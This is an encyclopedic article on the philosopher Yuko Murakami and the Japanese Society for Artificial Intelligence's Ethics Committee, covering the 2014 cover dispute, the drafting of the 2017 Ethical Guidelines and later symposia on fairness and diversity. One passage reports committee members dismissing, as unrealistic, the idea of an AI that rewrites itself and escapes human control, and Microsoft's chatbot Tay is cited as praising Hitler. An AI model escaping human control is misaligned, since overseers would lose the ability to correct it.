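# Yuko Murakami and the Ethics Committee of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence

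## The committee's founding and the record of Murakami's membership

Yuko Murakami (村上祐子) is a philosopher and logician at Rikkyo University in Tokyo who writes and lectures on the ethics of artificial intelligence. The Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence (JSAI, 人工知能学会) is the learned society of Japan's AI researchers. Its Ethics Committee (倫理委員会) first met in December 2014 to discuss AI and society, and later drew up the Ethical Guidelines that JSAI published for its members in 2017. Murakami's part in the committee's history is much less clear.

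Japanese discussions of this kind often use the abbreviation ELSI, for the ethical, legal and social issues that a technology raises. The idea dates from the Human Genome Project in the United States, which set out to examine the risks of a new science as well as its benefits. *令和５年度 第 19 回公開シンポジウム 開催報告*, a symposium report from the Japan Federation of Engineering Societies, explains that such work is difficult because a technology's effects on society are hard to foresee before it exists, and a service is very hard to control once it has spread. ELSI work may also mean slowing development. For these reasons the federation wanted philosophers and ethicists to take part, as well as the engineers who are pushing the technology forward.

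Murakami came to the subject from logic. Rikkyo University's *略歴等* (2026), a page of short faculty biographies, gives the path: a degree from the University of Tokyo, a Fulbright scholarship, a doctorate in philosophy from Indiana University, then posts at the National Institute of Informatics (NII) and Tohoku University before Rikkyo. The research it describes is an attempt to set out deductively how the concepts of agent and action behave. NII's *Murakami Yuko*, an entry in a national database of research grants, supplies dates. Murakami was at Tohoku from 2009 to 2017, first in science and then in letters, and at Rikkyo from 2018, where the database has Murakami as a professor in the Graduate School of Artificial Intelligence and Science from 2019. Between 2015 and 2017 Murakami led a grant project called "Singularity and logic of responsibility", the singularity being a hypothetical point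 after which technology advances explosively. So Murakami was already working on AI and responsibility during the committee's first years, from a philosophy post at Tohoku. (Other people share the name. One of them, an educational technologist at Hiroshima University, has also lectured on AI and ethics.)

### The cover of January 2014

A common account traces the Ethics Committee to a dispute over a magazine cover. In January 2014 JSAI renamed its journal from *Journal of JSAI* to *Artificial Intelligence* (人工知能) and replaced the columns of text and diagrams that had filled the cover for decades. AFP's *Japan academics sorry for 'robot' cleaning woman cover* (2014) described the new cover as showing an attractive young woman holding a sweeping brush, with a thick cable plugged into her back.

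The editors, Matsuo and Kurihara (2014), had explained the cover in the same issue, in *Announcement on name change and new cover design of the Journal*. They wrote that most people took no interest in JSAI but a good deal in artificial intelligence, and that the society wanted to reach them. They thought the field might have responded badly to the AI boom of the 1980s and hoped to do better this time. A crowdsourcing competition brought in about 100 designs in four weeks, and directors, editorial board members and the general public voted on them. The picture of the woman won by a wide margin among the editors and the public and came second among the directors. Matsuo and Kurihara admitted they had worried about whether it suited an academic journal, but they wanted a cover that people would pick up. They explained that its concept was "artificial intelligence in everyday life", represented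 by a vacuum cleaner that had become intelligent.

Many who saw the cover took it differently, and an argument broke out in December 2013, before the issue's cover date. Critics called the cover sexist because the artist had drawn the household machine of the future as a young woman and shown her cleaning. The foreign press soon covered the dispute. SIGCIS, a group of historians of computing, circulated a list of the coverage on its mailing list, including an *Asahi Shimbun* report of 9 January 2014 on accusations that the cover stereotyped women. AFP reported that housework in Japan still fell overwhelmingly to women, which helps to explain why few critics would have taken the picture as a neutral joke about vacuum cleaners.

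JSAI responded on 9 January with a statement on its website in the names of the chief editor and the deputy. They wrote that the design was "not intended to discriminate against women" but accepted that it could be read as suggesting that women should do the cleaning. They regretted that a public academic body had not thought harder about it. They added that artificial intelligence is difficult to draw because it has no physical form, and promised that the society would keep thinking about what a household robot should look like.

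That last point is about the closest the statement comes to a defence. The preface, which the editors wrote before the complaints, makes a fuller case for the cover, based on the open competition, the vote and the vacuum-cleaner concept. This case is a fairly good answer to a charge of malice but a poor one to the charge of stereotyping, because many voters can find a stereotype appealing without noticing that it is one. The chief editor seems to have come to a similar view. In a first-person account that the language-learning site LingQ reproduces, he conceded that the choice had been somewhat thoughtless. He recalled that the fuss died down as the editors issued statements and planned a feature of self-examination, and added that, for good or ill, the affair had taught many people the words "artificial intelligence".

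For the feature, published in March 2014, the journal turned to scholars from outside AI. Ikeda and Yamasaki (2014) approached the dispute through the study of visual representation in *Analyses on Opinions and Arguments of the Cover Design*. Shinobu Ikeda taught in a faculty of letters and Akiko Yamasaki at a women's university. Ten months later, Osawa (2015) announced a redesign and summarized the arguments in *Announcement about the Renewal of the Cover Design of "Artificial Intelligence"*.

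Hirotaka Osawa also co-wrote a case study of the affair for an international conference on human-computer interaction. In *Ethics and Social Responsibility*, Ema, Osawa and colleagues (2015) read the episode as a sign that AI researchers had too little dialogue and collaboration with the social sciences and humanities, a problem that an apology for one picture would not fix. They warned that this gap could in time damage the public's view of AI research.

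### Why JSAI set up a committee

The dispute over the cover could plausibly have led JSAI to form an ethics committee. JSAI's *倫理委員会の開催* (2016), a list of the committee's meetings, dates the first to 15 December 2014, eleven months after the apology. Yutaka Matsuo, who signed the preface, had been the journal's chief editor since 2012, as he noted in a lecture, *人工知能の未来* (Matsuo, 2015). His term ended in June 2014, and by September 2015 he was chairing the Ethics Committee, according to *Matsuo Yutaka*, an author page on nippon.com. Arisa Ema and Hiromitsu Hattori, two of the four researchers behind the case study, were on the committee by 2016. A third of the committee's members in 2016 had thus dealt with the cover directly, as editor or analyst.

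This overlap makes a connection likely, but it does not show that the dispute was the cause, and Matsuo gave different reasons in public. He introduced the committee in June 2016 with a set of slides, JSAI's *人工知能学会倫理委員会とは* ("What is the JSAI Ethics Committee?"). The slides begin with the difficulty of the subject, because researchers do not agree on a definition of artificial intelligence and their forecasts vary. Meanwhile AI was booming, and Matsuo feared that somebody outside the AI community might at any moment publish something like "three principles of artificial intelligence" without thinking it through. He did not want the subject to become a tool for politics or marketing. To prevent that, he thought, the society needed to understand the world it was working in and make itself heard by the public. One concrete thing it could offer for people to judge was a code of ethics for researchers,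 which was then in draft.

This is in some tension with the lesson of the cover affair, in which insiders had gone ahead without enough outside advice. The danger described in the slides is that outsiders will go ahead without the insiders. A society could have both worries at once, and both concern its standing with the public, but the slides give no hint of the cover affair.

The same goes for the fuller account that the committee published that autumn. In *人工知能と倫理* ("Artificial Intelligence and Ethics"), Matsuo, Nishida and colleagues (2016) wrote on behalf of all nine members and described the text as more or less the committee's agreed opinion. They set the committee's work against a growing public argument about AI and ethics, citing a fatal Tesla crash in Florida, the praise of Hitler by Microsoft's chatbot Tay, and the fear of mass unemployment. The crash and the chatbot both date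 from 2016, so neither can have prompted the committee's founding in 2014. The article does establish that JSAI was early. A study group at Japan's communications ministry took up similar questions in 2015, and the Cabinet Office followed with an advisory panel in May 2016. Official bodies that might write rules were therefore already meeting by the time Matsuo spoke of rules from outside.

The article also reports that the committee's AI specialists mostly rejected the idea that AI is a danger in itself, in the sense of a machine that rewrites itself and escapes human control, because no one knew how to build such a machine. But they accepted that experts had misjudged technologies before, and that the AI community owed the public an honest conversation about its anxieties. They saw a more realistic and immediate risk in the people who build and use AI.

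Matsuo's reasons are imperfect evidence about 2014, because he gave them eighteen months after the first meeting, while presenting a draft code. They explain why the committee wanted a code at least as much as why JSAI wanted a committee. The description of the mission also changed. In the 2016 slides, the task was to clarify AI's good and bad effects on society conceptually, share the results and discuss them. Matsuo (2017), in a statement that accompanied the finished Guidelines, put more emphasis on listening to the various voices in society and learning from the public. He also claimed that the committee had a duty to lead the national discussion because of its members' expertise. The newer wording is closer to what Ema and colleagues had asked for after the cover, though it is difficult to lead a discussion while also learning from it.

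The common account is therefore plausible in a weak form. The dispute gave several future members direct experience of a public quarrel about AI and probably made the society readier to act. But the society's own explanations from 2016 and 2017 do not support the stronger claim that JSAI founded the committee because of the cover.

### The evidence on Murakami's membership

The June 2016 slides list nine members: Matsuo, Ema and Koichi Hori of the University of Tokyo, Toyoaki Nishida of Kyoto University, Hideaki Takeda of NII, Hattori of Ritsumeikan University, the science fiction writer Satoshi Hase, the consultant Makoto Shiono and the science writer Katsue Nagakura. Murakami was not among them. The group was more varied than a learned society usually appoints, but nobody in it held a post in philosophy. The same nine signed the article of September 2016.

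All nine were still involved the following spring. JSAI's *【開催報告（詳細版）】2017年度人工知能学会全国大会「公開討論」* (2017) lists seven of them as panellists at the committee's public debate of 24 May 2017 and the other two, Ema and Nagakura, as moderators. The remaining panellists were Kurihara, Hiroshi Yamakawa of the media company Dwango, and Danit Gal, a guest from an ethics initiative of the engineering association IEEE. A committee member could have stayed in the audience, but since all nine took part and Murakami was neither a panellist nor a moderator, she probably had no seat on the committee while it wrote the draft code and turned it into the Guidelines.

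Murakami could have joined the committee later. On 6 August 2018 the committee posted a greeting from a new chair and updated its list of members, according to its notices page (お知らせ). New members are often appointed when the chair changes, and Murakami also joined Rikkyo that year. In 2019 Murakami published an article on AI, ethics and society (人工知能の倫理と社会) in JSAI's journal. This proves only contact with the society, since Ikeda and Yamasaki had written for the same journal as outsiders.

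None of three biographical sources confirms that Murakami has ever sat on JSAI's Ethics Committee, or gives a start date, an end date or an office. Rikkyo's 2026 page mentions no JSAI committee. *人工知能の倫理の現状* (Murakami, 2023), the slides of a lecture at a national research institute, gives only the Indiana doctorate and the Rikkyo post on its title page. The entry *Yuko Murakami* in researchmap, Japan's national directory of researchers, lists membership of a society for the philosophy of science.

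These omissions are weak evidence against membership, however, because the Rikkyo biography and the lecture slides also leave out a committee on which Murakami certainly has sat. This is the technology and ethics committee (SITE) of the Institute of Electronics, Information and Communication Engineers (IEICE), a separate and much broader engineering society. IEICE's *技術と社会・倫理研究専門委員会 委員会名簿* (2024) lists SITE's 25 members as of 22 February 2024, including Murakami as one of 18 expert members (専門委員), below the officers. The chair, Takushi Otani, and one of the two vice-chairs, Takeo Tatsumi, had been writing with Murakami on information ethics since 2015.

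The two committees are easy to confuse because each handles ethics for a Japanese technical society. Murakami's documented work on such a society's own rules appears to be connected with IEICE. In 2022, Murakami spoke at a SITE symposium on whether to revise a code of ethics. Murakami's 2018 survey of AI ethics, which discusses what researchers' codes can do, also appeared in an IEICE journal.

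## The drafting of the 2017 Ethical Guidelines

JSAI set up the committee while Hitoshi Matsubara was its president. Matsuo described the committee's early work in a talk on 24 May 2017, which the society recorded in its detailed Japanese report of that day's public debate, 人工知能学会 (2017). At first the members repeatedly argued about what the ethics of AI was, without settling it, so they decided to start with a code of ethics for researchers and build on that.

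### The draft code of June 2016

The committee presented a draft code, with a preamble and ten articles, on 6 June 2016 at JSAI's annual conference, where it had held its first public debate a year earlier. According to a notice at the top, the draft was a working text for gathering opinions and did not give the society's official view. Matsuo, Nishida and colleagues (2016), in *Artificial Intelligence and Ethics*, called the draft a first step towards ensuring that people who work on AI have a proper sense of ethics. The committee's accounts credit no individual drafter, so the drafters are its nine members in 2016, who did not include Murakami.

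The draft applied to all AI researchers and developers, whether or not they belonged to JSAI, and had them swear to observe it. The preamble's reason was that AI has general uses and may come to act autonomously, so it could affect people in areas its developers never imagined and do harm they never intended. Researchers were also to treat the code as a whole and not cite a single article to justify what they had done.

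NHK and many other news outlets reported on the draft. According to the society's list of committee notices, the committee posted the text on its website on 7 June, and on 30 June it posted a report of the debate and replies to the comments it had collected in the hall. It then invited further comments online.

### Tsuchiya's comments

Shun Tsuchiya, a philosopher then at Japan's national institution for academic degrees, sat on the panel on 6 June. In his two slides, which JSAI published, he began by asking why AI researchers may not yet talk about the ethics of AI. One reason he gave was that researchers had not decided what responsibility they bore to society for the results of their work. The other was that they were only one element in a society that contains AI, so they had no special claim to speak for the rest of it. But they were also citizens, he argued, and a code would let them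 show that they understood the ethics of ordinary citizens and were willing to explain their expert knowledge in terms others could follow. He compared this to the Hippocratic oath and said bluntly that the researchers needed to declare that they were not a cult.

Tsuchiya thus supported the code on humbler grounds than Matsuo had, as something researchers owed before they could expect anyone to listen.

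He then sorted the draft's articles into two groups. The duties not to harm others, to obey the law, to respect privacy and to be fair belonged to researchers as citizens. Honesty, checking results and warning of danger, educating the public, accountability and self-improvement belonged to them as experts. He thought that the expert duties overlapped and needed tidying. (Article 1, on contributing to humanity, appears in neither group.)

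Tsuchiya also asked for a "meta clause", under which researchers would both observe the code and make others observe it. He thought the text could be reorganised around the peculiarities of AI, including "the machine question", which concerns the moral standing of machines. Finally, he advised against declaring what researchers cannot do, and recommended leaving the specifics to separate guidelines for action.

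### From ten articles to nine

Matsuo gave two slightly different accounts of what happened next. On 28 February 2017, the day JSAI announced the board's approval, Matsuo (2017) wrote that ethics specialists and JSAI's editorial committee had commented on the draft, and that his committee had produced a revised version in December 2016, which became the Ethical Guidelines. In his talk that May, he said that the editorial committee and the board had commented on the December version and that his committee had revised it again. The second account fits better with his remark at the end of the same debate that the board had once voted the text down. He did not give the board's reasons.

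The approved text has nine articles. In JSAI's Japanese version, which is the better guide to what the board agreed, they run as follows.

| Article | Content | Draft articles behind it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Contribution to humanity | Serve peace, safety, welfare and the public interest; protect rights and dignity; try to remove threats to human safety | 1 |
| 2. Laws and regulations | Respect the law, intellectual property and contracts; do not harm others or use AI with intent to harm | 7, 8 |
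| 3. Privacy | Respect privacy and handle personal information as the law requires | 9 |
| 4. Fairness | Recognise that AI may cause inequality; take care not to discriminate in developing it | 3 |
| 5. Safety | Attend to safety, control and confidentiality; try to inform and caution users | New |
| 6. Integrity | Make no false or vague claims; explain the limits and problems of one's AI | 2 |
| 7. Responsibility to society | Check the results of one's work; warn of dangers; try to prevent misuse | 5, 10 |
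| 8. Dialogue and self-improvement | Learn from society, help it understand AI, keep improving one's skills | 4, 6 |
| 9. Compliance by AI | A condition for AI that is to join society | New |

The committee seems to have followed Tsuchiya's advice on the structure. Articles 2 to 4 cover what Tsuchiya called the duties of citizens and Articles 6 to 8 the duties of experts, in nearly the same order as the slides, though the committee merged several overlapping articles. The final text does not label the two groups. A member of the public asked about the order in 2017, but Matsuo never said where it came from. Still, the match is close enough that coincidence is unlikely.

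The Guidelines moved further from the advice on compliance. The draft contained an oath, but the Guidelines have neither an oath nor a duty to make others comply. They came closer to the advice not to declare the impossible, though perhaps for other reasons. Article 1 of the draft required researchers to eliminate threats to human safety, which no researcher can promise to do, whereas the final version says that they try to. Tsuchiya had proposed separate, detailed guidelines for action to make up for softer wording, but JSAI did not attach them.

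The change is clearest in the passages on misuse. Article 10 of the draft required researchers who discovered someone misusing AI to demand an explanation and, if it was inadequate, to take steps to prevent the misuse. Under the final Article 7, members recognise that others may use their work to cause harm and try to take steps to prevent this. The draft also held that people who discover or report misuse must not suffer for it, while in the final version members try to ensure that they don't. Hideaki Takeda, a committee member, explained at the 2017 debate that "should" had become "endeavour to" during the board's discussions so that the articles would not amount to obligations. The board kept firm duties to respect the law and to warn society of potential dangers in what members have made.

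Another change is harder to fault. Under Article 6 of the draft, researchers were to "enlighten" (啓蒙) society about what AI could and could not do, and to assert what they believed to be right wherever society was mistaken. Under its replacement, Article 8, members acknowledge that society contains many voices and earnestly learn from them.

Some of the cuts were substantive. The draft prohibited researchers from discriminating on grounds of race, nationality, religion, sex, occupation or disability, but the final article names no grounds. This is a slightly odd omission for a society whose best-known public embarrassment was an accusation of sexism. The final guidelines also omit the duty to repair unintended harm and a rule against reusing personal information for a new purpose without consent. Another deleted sentence said that researchers who judged existing law unsuited to the technology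 were answerable for what they then did. A board might understandably object to that sentence, since it could be read as permission to break the law on grounds of conscience.

### Whom the Guidelines bind

The Guidelines apply only to JSAI's members, and under the Japanese preamble they only have to try to act with the text as their guide. The English translation, *The Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence Ethical Guidelines*, is much stricter: members "shall undertake and comply with these guidelines". Anyone who knows only the English will therefore overestimate how binding the code is. Takeda's account of the board's discussions supports the Japanese wording.

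Neither version provides for complaints, investigations or sanctions. The only procedure is for interpreting or reviewing the text itself, which the committee meets to do when necessary, and the board must approve the result. (The English version mistakenly gives this power of approval to the committee.) Matsuo said in a statement in February 2017 that the committee had no pressing plan to check whether submitted manuscripts or particular research projects conformed, but would reconsider if most of the public and the members wanted some practical process.

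At the 2017 debate, an audience member asked whether the Guidelines restricted members' research. Matsuo replied that of course they did not, because JSAI was a free place. Toyoaki Nishida was less comfortable with this answer, because he thought a guideline with no constraint at all would be a little wrong. He distinguished constraints imposed by an institution from those that researchers feel in their own minds, and he wanted to discourage researchers from thinking only of papers and business.

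Without enforcement, a code can probably provide no more than Nishida's inner constraint, which works only on members who read the code and take it seriously. One person in the hall complained that the code was too difficult and had too many articles.

### The debate of 24 May 2017

The committee opened the debate to the public, and by JSAI's count about half of the audience were not members. The panel considered both the Guidelines and *Ethically Aligned Design*, a 138-page document from the IEEE's ethics initiative. JSAI's English version of the detailed report includes the talks but omits the panel discussion, which is available in full only in Japanese.

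Arisa Ema, the moderator, began by dividing the subject into three parts. Research ethics covers the social responsibility of researchers and scientific misconduct, and applies to every field. AI ethics covers the principles and governance of AI development, along with the technology's legal, economic and other social effects. Engineers cannot settle these matters without policymakers, economists, sociologists and ethicists. Ethical AI means AI that itself behaves morally, and trying to build it again raises the questions of what rights and autonomy are. Ema borrowed the scheme from neuroethics, which separates the ethics of neuroscience from the neuroscience of ethics.

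Ema placed the Guidelines mainly under research ethics, whereas the Cabinet Office's March 2017 report dealt with AI's effects on society and the IEEE document covered both AI ethics and ethical AI. This difference in scope helps to explain a complaint, submitted through an online form and read out by Ema, that the committee should include legal scholars and ethicists, as the IEEE did. Such specialists are perhaps not needed for a code about researchers' own conduct, but they are needed for the wider questions. The committee had acknowledged this need in its 2016 article, which called for more scholars from the humanities and social sciences, according to the second part published by JSAI.

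Other comments asked for more concrete questions and answers, dialogue with members as well as with society, and discussion of dual use (technology with both civilian and military applications). One person assumed that the committee had arisen from the cover affair and wanted it to address freedom of expression.

The sharpest exchange was about military use. Makoto Shiono, a committee member, asked Danit Gal of the IEEE initiative about autonomous weapons. Gal, who had worked on such systems during military service in Israel, answered that they were already in use and that some countries would keep developing them despite any ban. Gal then asked whether engineers should build something merely because they can. Satoshi Kurihara and Hiromitsu Hattori said in effect that engineers will build what is technically possible. Takeda said he would too, but he suspected that talk of making the world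 better was mostly an excuse, because nobody knows in advance whether a technology will do that. He suggested that researchers might in future have to identify and assess the social risks of whatever they make. Koichi Hori said he would never do military research himself, but pointed out that even a shogi program could help plan a war.

None of this contradicts Article 7, which requires members only to try to prevent misuse. But Takeda's suggestion would have required considerably more of them than the text he had helped write.

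### Article 9

The last article concerns AI itself. In JSAI's English version, AI "must abide by the policies described above in the same manner as" JSAI's members "in order to become a member or a quasi-member of society". The Japanese version differs in requiring that AI be *able* to comply with the Guidelines on a par with JSAI's members. Both versions set a condition for membership, without placing a duty on the AI systems of 2017 or guaranteeing admission to a system that meets the condition.

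Article 9 of the draft, on privacy, already covered "systems containing AI" as well as researchers. In its 2016 article, the committee had also discussed whether the law might one day recognise an "artificial person" (人工人) alongside natural persons and corporations. It imagined such persons competing on safety as companies compete for profit.

Matsuo's statement gave a different reason. He called the Guidelines reflexive because they apply to things that people make by following them, and compared this to Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics. In the May talk he added that if an advanced AI built another AI, the second AI would also have to comply. He thought that a public brought up on the cartoon robots Astro Boy and Doraemon could easily picture AI as a member of society. Above all, he wanted people to ask what being a member of society means, and what it would mean for a machine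 to follow ethical guidelines.

Gal praised the Guidelines for holding researchers and their technology to the same high standard, which Gal called revolutionary, but doubted whether Article 9 made sense. Gal asked how people could build a machine in the image of human intelligence when they do not yet understand that intelligence. Gal also saw a double standard in expecting machines to be as moral and responsible as people when no machine can yet bear responsibility. If AI is to be a member of society, Gal argued, somebody must work out its duties and responsibilities, and the Guidelines did not appear to take this into account. JSAI's English summary also lists rights.

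The committee's members defended the article in ways that are hard to reconcile. Matsuo repeated that it was there to provoke questions. Nishida, who had pushed for it, thought that giving AI some social or legal standing might help to control it, because AI was starting to make decisions about people's lives and property, in driving and in financial trading, while law and custom had developed to deal with humans. The novelist Satoshi Hase argued that nobody can yet define anything more ethical than a human being, so the human standard is the one available, and the committee could rewrite the article if AI ever surpassed it. Hori denied that the committee was taking any position on whether AI is equal to people, and said that society as a whole would have to decide.

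Gal's objection hardly weakens Matsuo's version, since a provocation succeeds if people argue about it. It is more serious for Nishida's, because a rule meant to control harmful AI needs someone to judge whether a system complies and to act if it stops complying, and Article 9 provides for neither. Nobody on the panel seems to have pointed out that, in the Japanese text, human members only try to act on the Guidelines, while AI must be able to comply with them.

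Gal later asked whether AI would be given freedom of expression once it became a partner to humans. Nishida thought it should be, because it might have better things to say than people do. Hase replied that an AI would first need to communicate well enough to account for its actions, and that one that could not explain itself would struggle to become a member of society.

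## The committee's public symposia and statements

The Ethics Committee had nothing to enforce under the Guidelines. Its work after 2017 was mostly public events, along with a few statements and a prize. JSAI's reports of the main events of 2019, 2020 and 2021 do not name Murakami as an organiser or speaker, and its notices of later events give only titles and dates.

### The 2019 session on the freedom of research

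In May 2017 Matsuo assured an audience that the Guidelines did not restrict anyone's research. On 4 June 2019 the committee addressed research freedom more broadly in a session titled "Is there freedom in AI research?" (AI研究に自由はあるか？) at JSAI's annual conference. By then ministries, companies, engineering societies, the OECD and UNESCO were discussing principles for AI, and the committee wanted researchers to consider how to respond, according to the society's report of the session, 人工知能学会 (2019).

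Hiroshi Nakagawa of the research institute RIKEN gave the keynote. Nakagawa had compiled a list of ethics documents from Japan and abroad, and found that recent ones focused less on autonomous, general AI and more on fairness, accountability and transparency. Five people then related their own work to the subject. Masahiko Osawa of Keio University, who aims to build the cartoon robot Doraemon, wanted to turn artefacts from "tools" into "companions". Takako Yoshida of the Tokyo Institute of Technology asked who is responsible if something goes wrong when a person and a robot drive or perform surgery together. Naoki Asakawa, a technology journalist who had joined the committee, recalled that the debate had begun among researchers in 2014 and then drawn in lawyers, ethicists and companies. Asakawa thought individual researchers and users now had to answer for the ethics of what they did.

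Hideaki Takeda, who moderated, asked the panel how to balance institutional and technical solutions. Masaki Suwa, from a research company of the Omron group, gave an example in which technology alone would not do. Insurance depends on uncertainty, so if AI reduces uncertainty, insurers may be able to exclude the vulnerable, and only social institutions can prevent that. Nakagawa used the trolley problem, the philosophers' puzzle about whom a runaway vehicle should hit. In Japan, Nakagawa said, ethicists and lawyers raise the problem and engineers try to build an AI that can solve it, whereas in Germany engineers see their job as designing traffic so that the problem never arises. (Murakami made a related complaint in a 2023 lecture: to call the trolley problem "difficult for AI" is already to make the issue too small.)

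Arisa Ema went furthest, saying that companies had come to see that fairness matters, but that neither they nor society are structurally fair. She said the debate about AI ought to lead people to re-examine those structures.

The society's report records no direct answer to the question in the title. The speakers mostly discussed who should carry responsibility and who should have a say.

### The statement on machine learning and fairness

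Six months later the committee and two other groups issued JSAI's *Statement on Machine Learning and Fairness* (2019), dated 10 December. The other groups were the machine learning systems engineering group of the Japan Society for Software Science and Technology and IEICE's group on information-based induction sciences and machine learning. The IEICE group is separate from the technology and ethics committee on which IEICE listed Murakami in 2024, and nothing connects Murakami with the statement.

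The groups cited one case in the text, an October 2018 Reuters report that Amazon had stopped using a hiring system after noticing it was biased against women. The opening slides from the January symposium, published by JSAI, add two more. One is Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which the committee had already cited in its 2016 article. The other is from November 2019, when someone the slides call an "AI researcher", in quotation marks, blamed machine learning for their own discriminatory remarks.

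The last case probably explains the wording of the first of the statement's two claims, that machine learning is "nothing more than a tool" to assist human decisions. People decide whether and how to use it, so they cannot pass the blame to it. The groups added that machine learning predicts the future from past examples, so it will reproduce past bias unless people intervene. The English text says that people "may need to" intervene, while JSAI's Japanese text says that they need to.

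The claim is in tension with Article 9 of the Guidelines, which treats AI as a possible member of society. The groups avoided a contradiction by limiting the statement to existing machine learning and excluding any future AI. The opening slides gave a now outdated description of machine learning as unable to find new concepts or flexibly apply what it has learned to other fields.

Second, the groups claimed that machine learning research can serve fairness. Researchers who try to define fairness mathematically find that the word covers many different criteria, and the groups hoped that spelling these out would help society discuss which it wanted.

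### The symposium of 9 January 2020

The groups presented the statement at a free public symposium in Tokyo. More than 300 people came, many of them from companies, according to JSAI. Toshihiro Kamishima of the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology explained the technical arguments for both claims.

In slides on JSAI's website, Kamishima argued that machine learning is a tool because users choose what to predict and supply the data, and the system only aggregates the outcomes in that data. Unfairness can enter in three ways. The data may record people's prejudices. The sample may be unrepresentative. A bank, for example, only learns whether the applicants it accepted repay their loans, but must make predictions about everyone who applies. Or the method's assumptions may fail, as when it favors a simple rule and treats rare cases as noise.

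Withholding sensitive information, such as race, from the system often fails as a remedy because other information can stand in for it. Where people of different races live in different districts, an address partly reveals race. One alternative is to require statistical parity, under which each group receives favourable predictions at the same rate. If S marks group membership and Ŷ = 1 is a favourable prediction, then P(Ŷ = 1 | S = 1) must equal P(Ŷ = 1 | S = 0). But the system has to consult the sensitive information to correct its predictions in this way. Somebody must therefore choose between a fair distribution and a procedure that ignores race.

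Kamishima nevertheless thought that algorithms were easier to correct than people, an argument taken from the economist Sendhil Mullainathan. In one experiment, researchers sent employers equivalent résumés under different names, and the interview invitation rate was 9.65% for one racial group and 6.45% for the other. Discovering such discrimination among people can take months, and training may not fix it. A medical system affecting about 100 million Americans was also unfair, because its designers had used spending on treatment as a proxy for how ill patients were, and spending depends on income and therefore on race. But investigators could find the cause in the design records and correct it.

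This supports the second claim quite well, as long as somebody keeps the records and has a reason to look at them. It does not show which criterion to choose. Kamishima (2026) put the difficulty more strongly in a July talk, *Impossibility between Fairness Criteria in Machine Learning*, saying that almost all the formal criteria cannot hold at once and that some AI regulations mishandle this.

The panel, which Nakagawa moderated, distinguished fairness (公平), the absence of bias, from equity (公正), which involves a judgement about what is right. In an example in Kamishima's slides, a ruler who beats everybody treats them all fairly but not equitably.

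### Objections to the "tool" claim

The other two speakers qualified the "only a tool" claim without rejecting it. In slides on JSAI's website, Osamu Sakura of the University of Tokyo started from the social shaping of technology, the view that society influences what a technology becomes, so a tool is not neutral even before anyone decides how to use it. Sakura advised understanding the technology's limits and deliberately designing the division of work between people and machines. Ema (江間), in *AI公平性に対する研究者コミュニティの社会的責任*, listed familiar conflicts, such as fairness against accuracy and privacy against convenience, and asked whether people ought to trade these values off at all. She also asked what role the research community had in that discussion, a question researchers can too easily avoid if they regard the technology as only a tool.

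Hiroshi Maruyama of the company Preferred Networks, who introduced the statement at the symposium, saw this danger. In his essay *人工知能研究者として私たちがすべきこと* ("What we should do as AI researchers"), he warned researchers not to dismiss criticism by saying that every new technology has a dark side and that technology itself bears no responsibility. The statement does not quite say this, since its signatories accept duties of their own, but a reader who remembers only its first heading could easily think it does.

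Two of Kamishima's own examples fit the claim less well. In one, an advertising system displayed text hinting at an arrest record more often when people searched for names associated with African Americans. Nobody had programmed it to do this; it had learned which text attracted the most clicks, and the clicks reflected searchers' prejudices. Saying that humans were responsible is true but not very informative, because the responsibility is spread among the designers, the advertiser and the many people who clicked.

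The other example concerns COMPAS, software that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending. An American judge rejected a one-year plea deal for Paul Zilly because of his high score and sentenced him to two years. The developer testified that the score was not designed for sentencing, and the judge reduced the term to eighteen months. Kamishima counted this as a success for clear specifications, but it was a partial one, since Zilly still received six months more than the deal. The software had assisted a human decision, as the statement says a tool should, and that assistance led to the longer sentence.

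The computer scientist Narayanan (2025) makes a more general objection in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, which is not about JSAI. Narayanan argues that an algorithm's statistical properties are at best vaguely related to what happens to people, so critics should examine the organisations and politics around it. The three groups could accept much of this, because they too held that society determines what is fair. The argument casts more doubt on their hope that better measurement would make society fairer.

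### The diversity symposium of 2021

Ema had argued that society's structures are unfair, and on 15 February 2021 the committee examined the AI research community in an online symposium, "Diversity and Inclusion in the AI Research Community". The symposium grew out of a special feature in the September 2020 issue of JSAI's journal, whose cover had caused the 2014 dispute. The feature's seven articles covered gender, nationality and the practice of giving characters to AI agents. According to JSAI, Yoji Kiyota, the head of the editorial committee, organised and moderated the event.

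Takayuki Itoh of Ochanomizu University, a women's university, said that men generally make up 80–90% of students in information science departments, and that this may put women off studying there. Many of Itoh's students wanted their first hackathon or programming contest to be women-only. Itoh also noticed that research and development centres limit where their staff can live, which may discourage women from careers in science.

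Mayumi Bono of the National Institute of Informatics described the conflict between building a research career and having children in the same years. Bono took up a five-year contract at 31, had a child the following year, and put off a second until she had a more secure post. It then took five years, including a long course of fertility treatment and a year's break for research overseas, before her second child was born in 2019. She wanted researchers to be able to talk about such things in public, and she wanted institutions to offer more flexible ways of working. In the panel discussion she added that people in a minority can find it hard to join an excited majority's conversation, even when asked for their opinion.

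Takako Hashimoto of Chiba University of Commerce, a former chair of the IEEE's Women in Engineering group, reported that women were 13.7% of the IEEE's roughly 420,000 members worldwide but only 4% in Japan. The group had 55% of its members in Asia, and Hashimoto pointed to the many women studying engineering in India and Malaysia, so Japan's low share is not simply an Asian pattern. The IEEE had changed faster at the top, where nine of its 32 directors were women. Hashimoto thought the main obstacle to board seats and awards was that few women applied, so her group supported women in applying.

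Some participants called for numerical targets at JSAI. Hashimoto suggested at least 30%, and wanted to include disabled people and people from overseas as well as women. Takeda, the committee's chair, did not adopt a target in his closing remarks. He said the committee needed to explore what it could do, and offered its existing prize as one concrete step. This was a thin response to an afternoon of fairly specific complaints. JSAI's report of the event also gives no figure for women among the society's members, without which a target would mean little.

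### The committee's work from 2022 to 2026

The committee next turned to generative AI, holding a symposium on creativity and copyright at the annual conference in June 2022, about five months before ChatGPT was released. On 25 April 2023 it posted a message on large generative models. According to its title, the message came from JSAI as a whole, whereas the committee and its two partners had issued the fairness statement.

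The committee's notices then became less frequent. The society lists none between that message and January 2025, a period when generative AI spread widely. The ten latest notices span almost five years, from August 2021 to June 2026, whereas the society posted ten in sixteen months in 2018 and 2019.

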